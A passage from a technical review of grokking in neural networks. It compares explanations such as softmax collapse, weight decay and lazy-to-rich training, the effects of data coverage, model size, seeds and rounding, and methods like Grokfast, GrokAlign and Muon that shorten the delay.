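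To test whether the collapse stops generalisation, Prieto and colleagues trained networks without weight decay on addition modulo 113. Held-out accuracy stopped improving when the collapse began. Both happened later with 64-bit numbers, which allow a lead of about 36.7, and earlier with less training data. When 40% of the table was used for training, the collapse came before held-out accuracy improved at all. Setting the gradient on the right answers to zero stopped generalisation in much the same way. This result is stronger evidence that the collapse plays a causal role than the timing alone.

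They tried two remedies. The first, StableMax, replaces exp(z) in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(z) = z + 1 if z is at least 0, and 1 / (1 − z) if z is negative

StableMax turns scores of 9, −9 and −9 into 10, 0.1 and 0.1, so the right answer's probability is 0.98 instead of being rounded to 1. With StableMax and no weight decay, networks grokked on three standard tasks, including sparse parity and addition modulo 113 when trained on 40% of the table. Their weight norms rose substantially as they grokked.

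The second remedy, ⊥Grad, removes the part of each update that only scales up the scores. This scaling usually comes from stretching the weights along their current direction, so the basic operation is

new gradient = g − ((w·g) / (w·w)) × w

where g is the original gradient. On addition modulo 113, this removed the delay, and the network generalised without first overfitting. StableMax lets a network continue past the plateau, while ⊥Grad avoids the plateau.

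StableMax changes the loss function as well as the rounding, so its success doesn't show that rounding alone was the problem. Tian suggests that it helps by slowing the fit, which leaves the hidden layer a useful gradient for longer. Barron and colleagues provide a cleaner test because they keep the usual softmax and correct only the arithmetic. They trained networks on a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay. The standard and corrected versions performed alike until held-out accuracy reached 61%, around step 1,250. The standard version then fell to 23% while the corrected one went on to 85%, so rounding did serious damage in this case.

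Softmax collapse doesn't arise with squared loss, which has no softmax and penalises outputs that overshoot their targets. Gromov and Kumar et al. used squared loss in their runs without weight decay, so their networks could keep learning when a network trained with cross-entropy might have stopped.

### Slingshots

Rounding may also explain an effect that Thilak and colleagues reported in 2022. As Bertolotti and Cazzola describe it, the norm of a network's last layer alternated between plateaus and rapid growth after the network had fitted its training data. Each burst of growth came with a spike in the loss and often a jump in held-out accuracy. Thilak and colleagues called this the slingshot mechanism and found that networks without slingshots showed no signs of grokking.

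Barron and colleagues attribute the spikes to the interaction between softmax collapse and Adam. Adam divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. During a collapse, the gradients nearly vanish, so this average shrinks towards zero. When a few examples drop back below the rounding threshold, their gradients return, and Adam divides them by this tiny average. This produces a very large step, which sharply increases the loss.

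Correcting the softmax removed the spikes. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, the corrected networks grokked sooner than the standard ones from all five random starts, and reached 100% held-out accuracy compared with an average of 94%. Slingshots are therefore not necessary for grokking. They may appear to help in networks with LayerNorm and no decay because each spike enlarges the weights, which reduces the relative size of later steps, much like lowering the learning rate.

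### Comparing the explanations

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay shrinks the weights | Weaker decay lengthens the delay in proportion | Theorem for ridge regression; experiments on digits and arithmetic | Networks grok without decay and with a growing norm |
| Circuit efficiency | A network loses the rule if its training set becomes too small | Ungrokking | Doesn't explain why the rule takes longer to learn |
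| Lazy-to-rich transition | A larger output scale lengthens the delay | Kumar and colleagues added and removed delays by changing the scale alone | A transformer left the lazy regime early and still grokked |
| Stages of feature learning (Li2) | Neurons learn single frequencies; larger tables need a smaller share of their entries | Proofs and experiments by Tian | Peaks known only for group tasks; no formula for the delay |
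| Slow convergence with fixed features | Linear models can generalise late | Exact analyses of simple models | Lazy networks fail on modular addition without nearly the whole table |
| Softmax collapse | Better arithmetic lets learning continue | Interventions by Prieto and colleagues and Barron and colleagues | Doesn't apply to squared loss |
| Slingshots | Generalisation follows spikes in the loss | Both often occurred together in runs by Thilak and colleagues | Networks grok without spikes |

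Several of these explanations can hold in the same run. Lazy training can explain why the first fit fails on unseen examples, and Tian's analysis can explain which features replace the random ones. Weight decay and the remaining training error can both help drive that change, and softmax collapse can stop it partway. Circuit efficiency is also compatible with a lazy start, since Kumar and colleagues accept that a network fits the data one way early on and another way later.

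They disagree with Varma and colleagues about whether the later solution must have a smaller norm. Their runs with a growing norm show that it need not, at least with squared loss and no weight decay. Varma and colleagues developed their account for cross-entropy with weight decay, so these runs limit the account's scope but don't refute it in that setting. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal link between weight norm and delayed generalisation as unclear.

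The delays in ridge regression, the linear classifier and the model from Gning and Dohmatob involve no new structure, because the features are present from the start and training only changes how much weight each one has. One way to check whether a network's delay is of this kind is to fit the same data with its starting features held fixed. If that version also generalises, the delay is not evidence of new features.

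## How do data, model size and chance decide whether the rule emerges?

The explanations so far cover how a network can generalise late, but not which networks will generalise at all. That depends partly on the training data. If the examples don't determine how the network should represent its inputs, further training can't provide the missing information.

### How equal sums arrange the embeddings

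Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, derive a minimum amount of data from a model that learns ordinary addition. (Ziming Liu also led *Omnigrok*.) The model gives each number n a trainable embedding Eₙ. It adds the embeddings of the two inputs and passes the result to a decoder, a small network that turns this point into an answer:

answer = decoder(Eₐ + E_b)

Suppose the training set contains 3 + 9 and 4 + 8, which both equal 12. Once the model fits both, the decoder gives the same answer for E₃ + E₉ and E₄ + E₈. If the decoder always gives different answers for different points, then E₃ + E₉ = E₄ + E₈. The four embeddings then form a parallelogram, with 3 opposite 9 and 4 opposite 8, and the step from 8 to 9 equals the step from 3 to 4.

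If the training set also contains 3 + 6 and 4 + 5, the step from 5 to 6 equals the step from 3 to 4 as well, so E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈. A model trained on 6 + 8 = 14 will therefore answer 14 for 5 + 9, even if 5 + 9 was not in its training set.

Each pair of equal sums adds one equation of this kind. With enough equations, the embeddings must be evenly spaced along a line, and the model can answer any sum whose value occurs in the training set. If there are too few, some embeddings can still move independently, and the model can fit every training example with an arrangement that gives wrong answers on other sums.

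The numbers 0 to 9 form 55 addition problems if order doesn't matter. Liu and colleagues calculated that a random training set becomes likely to determine the whole line when it contains around 40% of these problems, or 22. In their experiments, the line also began to form at about that share.

Their theory also explains why generalisation takes so long just above the threshold. The embeddings settle into a line at different speeds, and the slowest part takes time proportional to 1/(learning rate × λ₃), where λ₃ measures how strongly the data constrain that part. Below the threshold λ₃ is usually zero, and above it λ₃ tends to grow with the amount of data. This fits the steep increase in training time that Power and colleagues found as they removed equations. Unlike this threshold, the critical dataset size of Varma and colleagues depends on weight norm.

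The calculation replaces the real training loss with a simpler one that depends only on the embeddings, so it predicts trends better than exact times. It also assumes that different points get different answers. This is false for the pizza algorithm, where all points in a slice of the circle share one answer. For a transformer that learned addition modulo 53, the evidence is only that its embeddings formed a circle at the same time as it reached perfect held-out accuracy.

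### Four possible outcomes

A training set that determines the rule doesn't guarantee that a network will learn it. Liu and colleagues varied the training settings and sorted the runs into four groups, using 90% accuracy and a limit of 100,000 steps:

| Outcome | Fits the training data | Generalises | Time between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | yes | yes | under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | yes | yes | 1,000 steps or more |
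| Memorisation | yes | no | – |
| Confusion | no | no | – |

In one set of experiments, Liu and colleagues fixed the learning rate of the embeddings and varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay. A high decoder learning rate with little weight decay led to memorisation, because the decoder could fit almost any arrangement of the embeddings before they lined up. A high learning rate with strong decay led to confusion. Grokking occurred in a band between comprehension and memorisation, so they regard it as a sign of badly chosen settings.

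A transformer showed a similar pattern. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, brought the transformer's generalisation time below 1,000 steps and removed the delay. The transformer also generalised much faster with some weight decay on its decoder, whereas the simple model didn't need any.

### When memorising becomes faster than generalising

Song and Ye found that larger transformers learned modular division with a delay, but small ones did not. They explain this by comparing two times, measured in epochs. Generalisation time is how long a network takes to reach 99% held-out accuracy on division. Memorisation time is how long a network of the same size takes to reach 99% training accuracy on the same number of examples with random answers, which it can only memorise. They expect a delay if memorisation is faster.

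A simpler idea is that the delay begins once a network has enough weights to store its training answers. Modulo 113 there are 113 × 112 = 12,656 divisions, and half of them, 6,328, go into the training set. The network chooses each answer from 115 tokens (113 numbers and two symbols), so specifying one takes log₂ 115, or about 6.85 bits. The training answers therefore contain about

6,328 × 6.85 ≈ 43,300 bits

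In tests on random data, the transformers stored about 0.785 bits per weight. The training answers contain about 43,300 bits, so storing them should take about 55,000 weights, but some networks larger than this still generalised without a delay.

The speed of memorisation matters too. It depended almost entirely on f, the share of the network's capacity that the answers would fill:

f = bits in the training answers / (0.785 × number of weights)

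memorisation time ≈ 12.068 × exp(11.109 × f) epochs

For p = 113, a network with 200,000 weights has f ≈ 0.276 and a predicted memorisation time of about 260 epochs. With 1,000,000 weights, f falls to 0.055 and the predicted time falls to about 22 epochs.

Generalisation time also falls as networks grow, but at first not as steeply. To find where the two times cross, Song and Ye fitted a second pair of formulas to results for ten primes between 97 and 139. With P for the number of weights, these are

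generalisation time ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11)

memorisation time ≈ 2.94 × exp(15.5 × f)

For p = 113, they give:

| Weights | Memorisation time (epochs) | Generalisation time (epochs) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | about 210 | about 120 | no delay |
| 1,000,000 | about 7 | about 21 | delay |
| 10,000,000 | about 3 | under 2 | no delay |

The individual times are rough, since the two formulas for memorisation differ by a factor of three at a million weights, so Song and Ye also compared the measured curves. Across the ten primes, ranking networks by the size at which the curves crossed gave almost the same order as ranking them by the size at which delays began, with a correlation of 0.988. But delays typically began in networks about 32% smaller than predicted. Modulo 113, all ten runs already had a delay at about 138,000 weights, although the crossing calculated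 from the formulas was at about 240,000.

The same association appeared when Song and Ye changed the weight decay, learning rate, share of data used for training or arithmetic operation, although the size of the error varied. Their tests of starting weights and depth were inconclusive.

"Delay" also means something weaker here than in Power and colleagues' division run. Song and Ye count a network size as consistently delayed if all ten runs have any delay, even one epoch. When they retrained a group of networks on other hardware, the shortest delay at each size was at most 16 epochs, or about 300 steps. Liu and colleagues would count a delay of that length as comprehension.

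They measured training accuracy with dropout on and held-out accuracy with it off. Measuring training accuracy without dropout would have made the memorisation times 2 to 14 times shorter, so some of the runs without a delay might have shown one.

### Why larger tables can remove the delay

The formulas predict a delay only within a range of network sizes. As networks grow, memorisation time drops quickly and then levels off near three epochs, while generalisation time keeps falling until it is again the shorter of the two. For p = 113, the predicted range runs from about 240,000 to 5 million weights.

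A larger prime narrows this range from both ends. The number of training examples grows roughly as p², which makes memorising slower at every network size. Generalisation time, measured in epochs, falls slightly, partly because each epoch contains more training steps. At a prime near 168, the two curves meet at only one size, about 1.8 million weights. For larger primes, the formulas predict that networks of any size generalise faster than they memorise, so no size should show a consistent delay.

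Song and Ye derived this limit from primes up to 139, with a 95% interval of 149 to 193. When they then tested larger primes, five combinations of network size and a prime above 168 (173, 181 or 191) still showed a delay in all ten runs. No combination with 193, 197 or 199 did.

Most of the networks learned division without a delay. At p = 199, Song and Ye trained networks of 19 sizes, with ten runs each. In 157 of these 190 runs, the network learned the rule at least as quickly as it fitted the training data. Another 30 runs had a delay, and three remained unresolved.

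### How much of the task the examples cover

The single-author preprint *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) measured how success depends on coverage, the share of all possible examples that the training set contains. The network had 11,856 weights, so Ootani could repeat each experiment many times. It started from a published language model that performed at chance on standard tests.

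A run counted as successful if its held-out accuracy reached 70% at any point. In the runs Ootani plotted, held-out accuracy rose soon after training accuracy, so the success rates measure how often networks generalised, not how often they did so late.

In the main task, the network calculated a·b + c·d modulo M from four digits. There are 10,000 possible inputs, and success depended sharply on how many of them were in the training set:

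| Modulus M | 5% coverage | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 9 | – | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 10 | – | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Ootani attributes the differences mainly to the number of possible answers. On a task with 1,000 inputs and 60% coverage, all runs succeeded for moduli up to 8, but only half did for modulus 9 and 30% for modulus 10. This pattern did not hold at 30% coverage, where all ten runs failed for modulus 5 and all ten succeeded for modulus 6.

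Another possible explanation is that some digits are interchangeable. Modulo 7, the digits 0 and 7 are equivalent, as are 1 and 8, and 2 and 9. The 10,000 inputs therefore represent 2,401 different problems, so a training set of a given size contains more examples of each one on average. This may also explain why Ootani's threshold rises with the modulus, while the share of the table required in Tian's theorem falls. A larger modulus also means more inputs in Tian's tables, whereas Ootani used the same ten digits for every modulus.

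Splitting a task into parts can let the same number of examples cover a larger share of the possible inputs. Ootani trained one network on 160 examples of a·b + c·d modulo 10, which are 1.6% of the possible inputs, and it failed in all ten runs. Ootani then trained one network on 80 multiplications and another on 80 additions, which are 80% of the possible inputs for each operation. Used in sequence, these two networks succeeded on the full task in all ten runs with weight decay of 0.1, and in four of ten with 0.01.

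The split also gives the networks the intermediate results. To check whether this explains the gain, Ootani trained a single network on the original 160 examples to write out both products before the final answer. It still failed in all ten runs.

Better coverage therefore explains the result, but this doesn't show that the separate networks learned a rule. In one run, the pair was right 97% of the time if the addition network had seen the required sum in training and 10% of the time if it had not. Some addition networks generalised, but much of the success came from memorising two small tables. The experimenter also had to know how to divide the task.

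More weights can't make up for information that the examples lack. In the follow-up preprint *Small Enough to Know Everything*, Ootani (2026) trained networks with 12,000, 1 million and 50 million weights to add two digits modulo 10. In some runs, the training set left out one, two or three whole rows of the addition table. Given a stated set of possible rules, Ootani calculated that the best achievable test accuracy in these runs was 71%, 43% or 14%, respectively. None of the 144 networks, at any size, did significantly better than its limit.

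### When more data slows learning

More examples usually shorten training once a network has enough of them to generalise. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) found an exception when they trained transformers on the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, a method for comparing DNA sequences. The transformers read two five-letter strings and produced a 6 × 6 table, in which each inner entry depends on three neighbouring entries and one pair of letters. An answer counted as correct only if every entry was right.

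The networks reached high held-out accuracy in the fewest steps with a dataset of intermediate size. Larger datasets required more steps, except for direct multiplication of three-digit numbers. The averages exclude runs that never reached the required accuracy, so they measure how quickly successful runs got there, not how likely a run was to succeed.

To find a reason, So and colleagues studied cellular automata, in which a simple rule repeatedly updates a row of zeros and ones. Under Rule 110, more data first sped up learning and then made little difference. Under Rule 150, networks rarely generalised. The slowdown appeared under Rule 90, which sets a cell to 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1.

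If zeros and ones are equally common, knowing only one neighbour does not help predict a cell's next value under Rule 90. But if 14 of the 20 cells in a row are 1, a cell whose left neighbour is 1 probably has a 1 on its right too, so it becomes 0 about 68% of the time. A network could use this pattern as a first approximation before it learns to combine both neighbours.

So and colleagues tested this by training networks on rows with 13 to 15 ones. With large datasets, these networks generalised to ordinary rows in substantially fewer steps than networks trained on ordinary rows. Small random samples contain weaker hints of the same kind by chance, which fade as the sample grows. Removing one type of hint from a set of 2,000 examples made the networks slower to fit the set on average, but it also changed other features of the data.

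The DNA task points to a second possible cause. So and colleagues added four random digits to each answer, which the network could only memorise. Memorising them took longer as the dataset grew, so any part of the task that the network still memorises could also take longer to learn. They didn't measure chance hints in the DNA task, so their explanation is better supported for Rule 90.

### Do larger networks generalise sooner?

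In a single-author paper, Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, compared 384 combinations of settings for networks with two hidden layers. The tasks were addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. Among the 297 runs that generalised within 150,000 steps, the time to generalise was roughly proportional to

width^(−0.27) × training share^(−2.04) × learning rate^(−0.50) × weight decay^(−0.64)

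Doubling the training share therefore divides the time to generalise by about 4.1. Doubling the weight decay divides it by about 1.6, doubling the learning rate by 1.4, and doubling the width by only 1.2. Kataria estimates that computation per step grows with the square of the width, so doubling the width more than triples the total computation needed to generalise.

The formula explains about 73% of the variation among successful runs, but it shouldn't be used close to the data threshold. It predicts that training takes about 1.45 times as long when coverage falls from 30% to 25%, but Power and colleagues found an increase of more than fivefold over the same range for products in S5.

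In Ootani's follow-up, larger networks needed more epochs. On one version of digit addition, the median rose from 700 epochs at 12,000 weights to 2,300 at 50 million. Size made a greater difference when Ootani gave some digits one meaning as the first input and another as the second, so one embedding per digit could no longer serve both positions. With five such digits, 7 of 12 networks succeeded at the smallest size, compared with 2 of 12 at 1 million weights and none of 12 at 50 million.

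Ootani also trained the largest networks with two lower learning rates and, separately, for three times as long. At most one in 12 networks succeeded in each case, so neither change solved the problem.

Larger networks weren't always faster on language either. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) reports that, on most datasets, a model with 35 million weights reached 80% validation accuracy earlier than one with 130 million. So Song and Ye's finding that larger transformers generalise in fewer epochs doesn't hold for all tasks and training methods.

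### Depth, activation functions and weight decay

Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained networks on 20% of the table for addition modulo 97. Two-layer networks generalised in four of five runs, while four-layer networks failed in all five. Eight-layer networks generalised in three of five, but they were also wider and had residual connections, shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it.

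Four-layer networks can generalise without such shortcuts. In another experiment by Manir and Rupa, they did so in all five runs when they were twice as wide and had a higher learning rate and a quarter of the weight decay. The four-layer networks that failed had not fitted their training data, so their outcome was confusion rather than memorisation.

The choice of activation function, which each neuron applies to its input, also depended on the other settings. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU, and tanh is an S-shaped curve. The table gives the successful runs and their average delay in steps:

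| Activation | Narrower networks, stronger decay | Wider networks, weaker decay |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 (45,600) |
| ReLU | 2 of 5 (266,000) | 5 of 5 (196,800) |
| Tanh | 3 of 5 (242,667) | 2 of 5 (188,000) |

Among the activation functions, GELU was the worst in one setting and the best in the other. The activation function may affect the speed of learning more than the resulting structure. In one GELU network and one ReLU network, five frequencies accounted for about 75% of the variation in the embeddings after generalisation.

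Weight decay had a clearer effect. In the wider GELU networks, the average delay was 220,000 steps at a setting of 0.0001, about 45,000 at 0.0005 and about 25,000 at 0.001. The delay was roughly inversely proportional to the weight decay, as the theories of weight decay predict. At 0.002, the networks could no longer fit their training data. Kataria also found that nearly all runs generalised at settings of 1 or more, but fewer than 60% did at 0.1.

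Kataria suggests that weak weight decay leaves networks permanently in the memorising solution. The experiment doesn't establish this, because many runs with weak weight decay did generalise and the others may have needed more than 150,000 steps.

Ootani found a similar rise and fall on addition modulo 10 with 80% coverage. The success rate was 20% without weight decay, 27% at 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and 0% at 1.0. In the follow-up, networks that started from random weights succeeded in all 12 runs at both 0.1 and 0.3, at all three sizes. Ootani therefore concludes that the fall came from the first study's set-up. But the follow-up didn't test weight decay of 1.0, so it doesn't rule out a fall at stronger decay.

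In the follow-up, weak weight decay led to more failures in larger networks. At a weight decay of 0.01, 10 of 12 runs succeeded with 12,000 weights, 8 of 12 with 1 million and 1 of 12 with 50 million. The runs were limited to 15,000 epochs, so some of those that failed might have succeeded with more training.

### How much depends on chance

Runs with identical settings can have very different results. In Manir and Rupa's two-layer networks, the delay ranged from 20,000 to 210,000 steps in four runs, and the fifth didn't generalise within 400,000. A number called the seed determines the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Kataria repeated ten combinations of settings with five seeds each and found much less variation, typically about 8%.

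Too few runs can also make a setting look better than it is. When Manir and Rupa looked for the best weight decay for a transformer, a value of 5 gave an average delay of 24,000 steps in three runs, compared with 44,000 for a value of 1. In tests with five runs each, both values averaged 50,800 steps.

Ootani showed that even the seed doesn't fully determine the outcome. A computer rounds the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Changing the number of processor threads changes this order without changing the intended calculation. Ootani trained networks on addition modulo 10 with 300 seeds, once with one thread and once with four. For 49 of the seeds, one run succeeded and the other failed. Between the two runs, accuracy fell from 80% to zero with one seed and rose from 25% to 100% with another.

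The success rate hardly changed, with 74 successes on one thread and 81 on four. Switching between a processor and a graphics card changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds, but the total successes were 86 and 85. Rounding affected which runs succeeded but had no measurable effect on how many did.

The test sets in these experiments contained only 20 sums, so a single answer changes accuracy by five percentage points. Ootani also used the best accuracy from the whole run, so a brief lucky score could count as the result. In the follow-up, four networks appeared to exceed their theoretical limits when judged by their best accuracy, but none did by its final accuracy. This weakness may explain some of the changed outcomes near the 70% threshold, but not changes as large as 80% to zero.

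Ootani's early results had suggested three striking conclusions, which larger or better-controlled experiments then refuted:

- The network seemed unable to learn a·b + c·d modulo 10, since all ten runs failed at about 8% coverage. It learned the task at 40% coverage.
- Changing the number of threads seemed to reduce success from 95% to 55%. The 300 paired runs showed no such effect.
- Using a graphics card seemed to reduce success from 95% to 45%. The 100 paired runs showed almost no difference.

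Ootani attributes all three errors to chance differences between seeds. That explanation fits the second and third, but the first came mainly from too little data. Even with ten runs, the measured success rate has a margin of error of about 15 to 30 percentage points. Studies with three to five runs per setting can therefore detect large effects but can't reliably rank settings with similar results.

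| Condition | Effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Networks fail below a threshold; above it, more data usually speeds up generalisation | Strong: theory and experiments from several teams, though the threshold varies by task |
| Very large training sets | Can slow learning on some tasks | Moderate: several tasks, one team |
| Network size | Larger networks memorise faster, which can create a delay; the effect on generalisation time varies | Moderate for modular division; mixed elsewhere |
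| Weight decay | Stronger decay speeds up generalisation until the network can't fit its training data | Strong for the speed-up; the best setting varies widely |
| Learning rate | Higher rates shortened training in Kataria's runs | Limited: mostly one run per setting, and Tian found that a high rate can lead to memorisation |
| Depth | No consistent effect | Weak: width and other settings changed along with depth |
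| Activation function | GELU is faster than ReLU if weight decay allows the network to fit its data | Moderate: five runs per setting |
| Seed | Can change the delay tenfold or decide whether a run succeeds | Strong that it matters; the size of the effect varies |
| Rounding | Changes which runs succeed, with no measurable effect on how many | Strong for one very small network; untested in large ones |

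## Can the same structure be learned without the long training?

A network can get past the plateau without longer training. Liu and colleagues removed most of the delay by holding a transformer's weight norm at a low level, and Prieto and colleagues did so with ⊥Grad. If a network can learn the same rule from the same examples in far fewer steps, the plateau came from the training method and wasn't necessary for learning the structure. That conclusion doesn't follow if the faster method also gives the network new information about the task.

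### Amplifying the slow part of the gradient

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, treat the gradient of each weight as a signal over time. Part of it changes from batch to batch, and part of it keeps pointing the same way for many steps. Their hypothesis is that the fast part leads to memorising and the slow part to generalising, so they amplify the slow part. Each training step works as follows:

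1. Calculate the gradient as usual.
2. Average the gradients of the last 100 steps.
3. Multiply this average by a gain, such as 5, and add it to the current gradient.
4. Pass the result to the optimiser.

If a weight's gradient has been 0.1 for 100 steps, it becomes 0.1 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.6. If it has alternated between 0.1 and −0.1, the average is zero, so the current gradient stays the same.

Storing 100 old gradients for every weight takes a lot of memory, so a second version keeps a single running average:

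new average = 0.98 × old average + 0.02 × current gradient

Lee and colleagues tested both versions on multiplication modulo 97, using a two-layer transformer and the Adam optimiser:

| Training method | Steps to 95% held-out accuracy | Speed-up in steps | Speed-up in clock time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam without weight decay | 39,890 | – | – |
| Average of 100 gradients added | 2,940 | 13.6 | – |
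| The same, but only from step 500 | 1,920 | 20.8 | – |
| Average of 100 gradients and weight decay of 0.01 | 790 | 50.5 | 20.5 |
| Running average and weight decay of 0.005 | 910 | 43.8 | 43.8 |

The network had fitted its training data by about step 500, so the third row shows that the amplification works even when it starts after memorisation. The fast part of the gradient is still necessary. When Lee and colleagues replaced the gradient with its average, training did not converge.

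The speed-up of over 50 times comes from two changes that the baseline lacks, the amplification and the weight decay. Weight decay of 0.01 alone made training unstable, so decay alone doesn't explain the gain. But the baseline is slow for this task. In *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, Wang (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on the same operation with AdamW, and it reached 95% after 2,250 steps on average. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the speed-up over a good ordinary set-up is closer to threefold.

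Lee and colleagues also cut the delay on handwritten digits by a factor of 22. They had created that delay by making the starting weights eight times larger than usual, so most of the time they saved would not have been needed with normal starting weights.

In the multiplication runs, training with amplified gradients produced final weights about 16 times closer to the starting weights than the baseline's. Lee and colleagues therefore doubt that the two methods reach the same state, but they didn't look for the circuit. The distance alone doesn't show whether the networks compute the answer differently, because networks can implement the same algorithm with other frequencies or smaller weights.

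### Aligning the network with its training examples

*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) describes GrokAlign, a method that acts on the network's Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output changes when each input value changes slightly. A network is aligned with a training example x if every row of the Jacobian at x is a multiple of x. Its outputs then change when x is scaled up or down, but not when x moves slightly in a direction at right angles to itself.

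In the linear model with weights (4, −2), the gradient never corrected one part of the weights because that part didn't affect the training answer. A deep network's Jacobian can contain parts like this at every training example. GrokAlign shrinks them by penalising the squared size of the Jacobian at those examples. In a linear model without an offset, the Jacobian is the weights, so the method reduces to an ordinary penalty on large weights, whereas in a deep network it penalises how strongly the output responds to changes in the input.

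Walker and colleagues compared GrokAlign with Grokfast and with ⊥Grad, using ten random starts for each combination. The table gives the average number of epochs until the network generalised, with the number of successful runs where it was below ten:

| Task | Baseline | Grokfast | ⊥Grad | GrokAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (a two-class task with 39,998 noise inputs) | 148 | 148 | 59 (2 runs) | 97 |
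| Sparse parity | 2,000 | 1,629 (9 runs) | 242 | 101 |
| Digits, cross-entropy loss | 2,070 | 2,230 | 2,570 | 329 |
| Digits, squared loss | 7,630 | 7,300 (1 run) | none | 1,170 |
| Addition modulo 61 | 265 | 251 | none | 166 |

GrokAlign is the only method that succeeded in every run and was significantly faster than the baseline on every task. Its speedup ranges from 1.5 times on XOR and 1.6 times on addition to about 20 times on sparse parity. These figures count epochs, and each epoch takes longer with GrokAlign because it also requires calculating the penalty and its gradient. The two smallest speedups could therefore shrink or disappear in clock time. On digits, Walker and colleagues also started from weights four times the usual size.

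The comparison puts Grokfast at a disadvantage. Walker and colleagues chose its settings by testing four combinations on a single random start, then used a gain of 0.1 on all tasks. The slow part of the gradient therefore grew by at most 10%, compared with 200% or 500% in the multiplication runs from Lee and colleagues. Results close to the baseline are unsurprising with so little amplification. ⊥Grad failed on addition modulo 61 within the limit of 1,000 epochs, although it had removed the delay modulo 113 for Prieto and colleagues. Its benefit therefore depends heavily on the set-up.

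### The Muon optimiser

Muon reshapes each update rather than adding to the gradient. It combines a weight matrix's recent gradients and splits the result into independent directions with different strengths. It then makes the strengths roughly equal, a step called orthogonalisation. If two directions have strengths of 10 and 0.1, both become about 1, so training moves about as far along the weak direction as along the strong one.

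Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold (2025), in *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking*, compared Muon with AdamW on modular arithmetic, greatest common divisors and parity. Muon took 103 epochs on average to reach 95% held-out accuracy, and AdamW took 153. They gave both optimisers equivalent weight decay, but don't report tuning the learning rate for each. Their training sets for modular addition and division contained 80% of the table, which usually leaves little delay between fitting the training data and generalising for an optimiser to shorten.

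Wang separated Muon's orthogonalisation from a rule that scales each update by the shape of the weight matrix. With the scaling rule alone, networks were no faster than with AdamW. Orthogonalisation alone was enough for the full speed-up. On addition modulo 97, eight random starts gave these averages:

| Optimiser | Step at which accuracy first reaches 95% | Step from which it stays there |
|---|---|---|
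| AdamW | 2,388 | 4,932 |
| Muon | 1,750 | 1,750 |
| Orthogonalisation only | 1,630 | 1,630 |
| Orthogonalisation only, rough version | 1,395 | 3,800 |

Muon makes the strengths approximately equal by repeating a calculation five times, while the rough version does the calculation once. The rough version reached the threshold first, so it would rank best on that measure alone, but in six of eight runs its accuracy later collapsed, to as low as 23%.

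In Wang's tests, Muon took 27% fewer steps than AdamW to first reach 95%, but only 23% less computation and 17% less clock time. This advantage depends on the settings and the task. When Wang tripled the learning rate, AdamW first reached 95% after 838 steps and Muon after 881, so tuning AdamW saved more steps than switching to Muon had. Both became less stable at that rate. On subtraction, Muon took 8,925 steps and AdamW took 5,850.

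Wang is also one of the few to check what the faster networks had learned. With AdamW, the embeddings concentrated on a few frequencies, as in Nanda and colleagues' transformer. With Muon, the embeddings spread almost evenly over all frequencies, and the largest strength in the network's weight matrices was about a third of that with AdamW. Wang concludes that Muon finds a different solution.

Wang measured how far the embeddings had moved from their random starting values, to rule out that Muon had left them unchanged. The distance was 0.994 times their starting size with Muon and 0.996 with AdamW. This check is weaker than it looks, because the distance would also be 0.994 if weight decay had shrunk the starting embeddings to 0.6% of their size without changing their pattern. The measurement also averages over the whole embedding, so it could miss individual parts that each use one frequency.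 Muon networks may well do addition another way, but nobody has yet worked out how.

### Borrowing embeddings from a smaller network

*Let Me Grok for You* (2025) describes a method called GrokTransfer, which moves part of the learning to a cheaper network. A small network first trains on the task, and the large network then starts from its embeddings. The large network's embedding table is a product of two trainable matrices,

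E = A × B

where A has one row per symbol and as many columns as the small network's embeddings, and B stretches these rows to the size the large network needs. If the small network uses 4 values per symbol and the large one 128, the large network's embeddings can still vary in only 4 independent directions. This restriction leaves less room for arbitrary arrangements of the symbols.

According to *Let Me Grok for You*, embeddings from the small network can be enough for the large network to generalise without delay, even if the small network still makes errors on test data.

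Both networks use the same training set, so the method adds no information about the task. The large network's long plateau was therefore avoidable. The representation still had to be learned, but a small network could supply it with less computation. A fair comparison has to include the small network's training, which a plot of the large network's steps leaves out.

*NeuralGrok* (2025) requires more of this hidden extra work because a second network learns how to transform the gradients. Training that network involves updating a copy of the main network on one part of the training data and checking the result on another.

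### Building the representation in

A designer who knows the rule can give the network a suitable representation before training starts. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) tests two restrictions on a network learning addition modulo 113 from 30% of the table. One bounds the geometry of the network's internal representations, and the other forces the network to combine its two inputs without regard to their order. Both are meant to remove the freedom that makes memorising possible, so that the network skips the plateau.

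Ignoring the order of the two numbers also increases how many pairs the training set covers. If it contains a random 30% of the ordered pairs, about 51% of all pairs appear in it in one order or the other (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3). More coverage usually shortens the delay by itself, so a faster result would partly reflect having been given the fact that order doesn't affect a sum.

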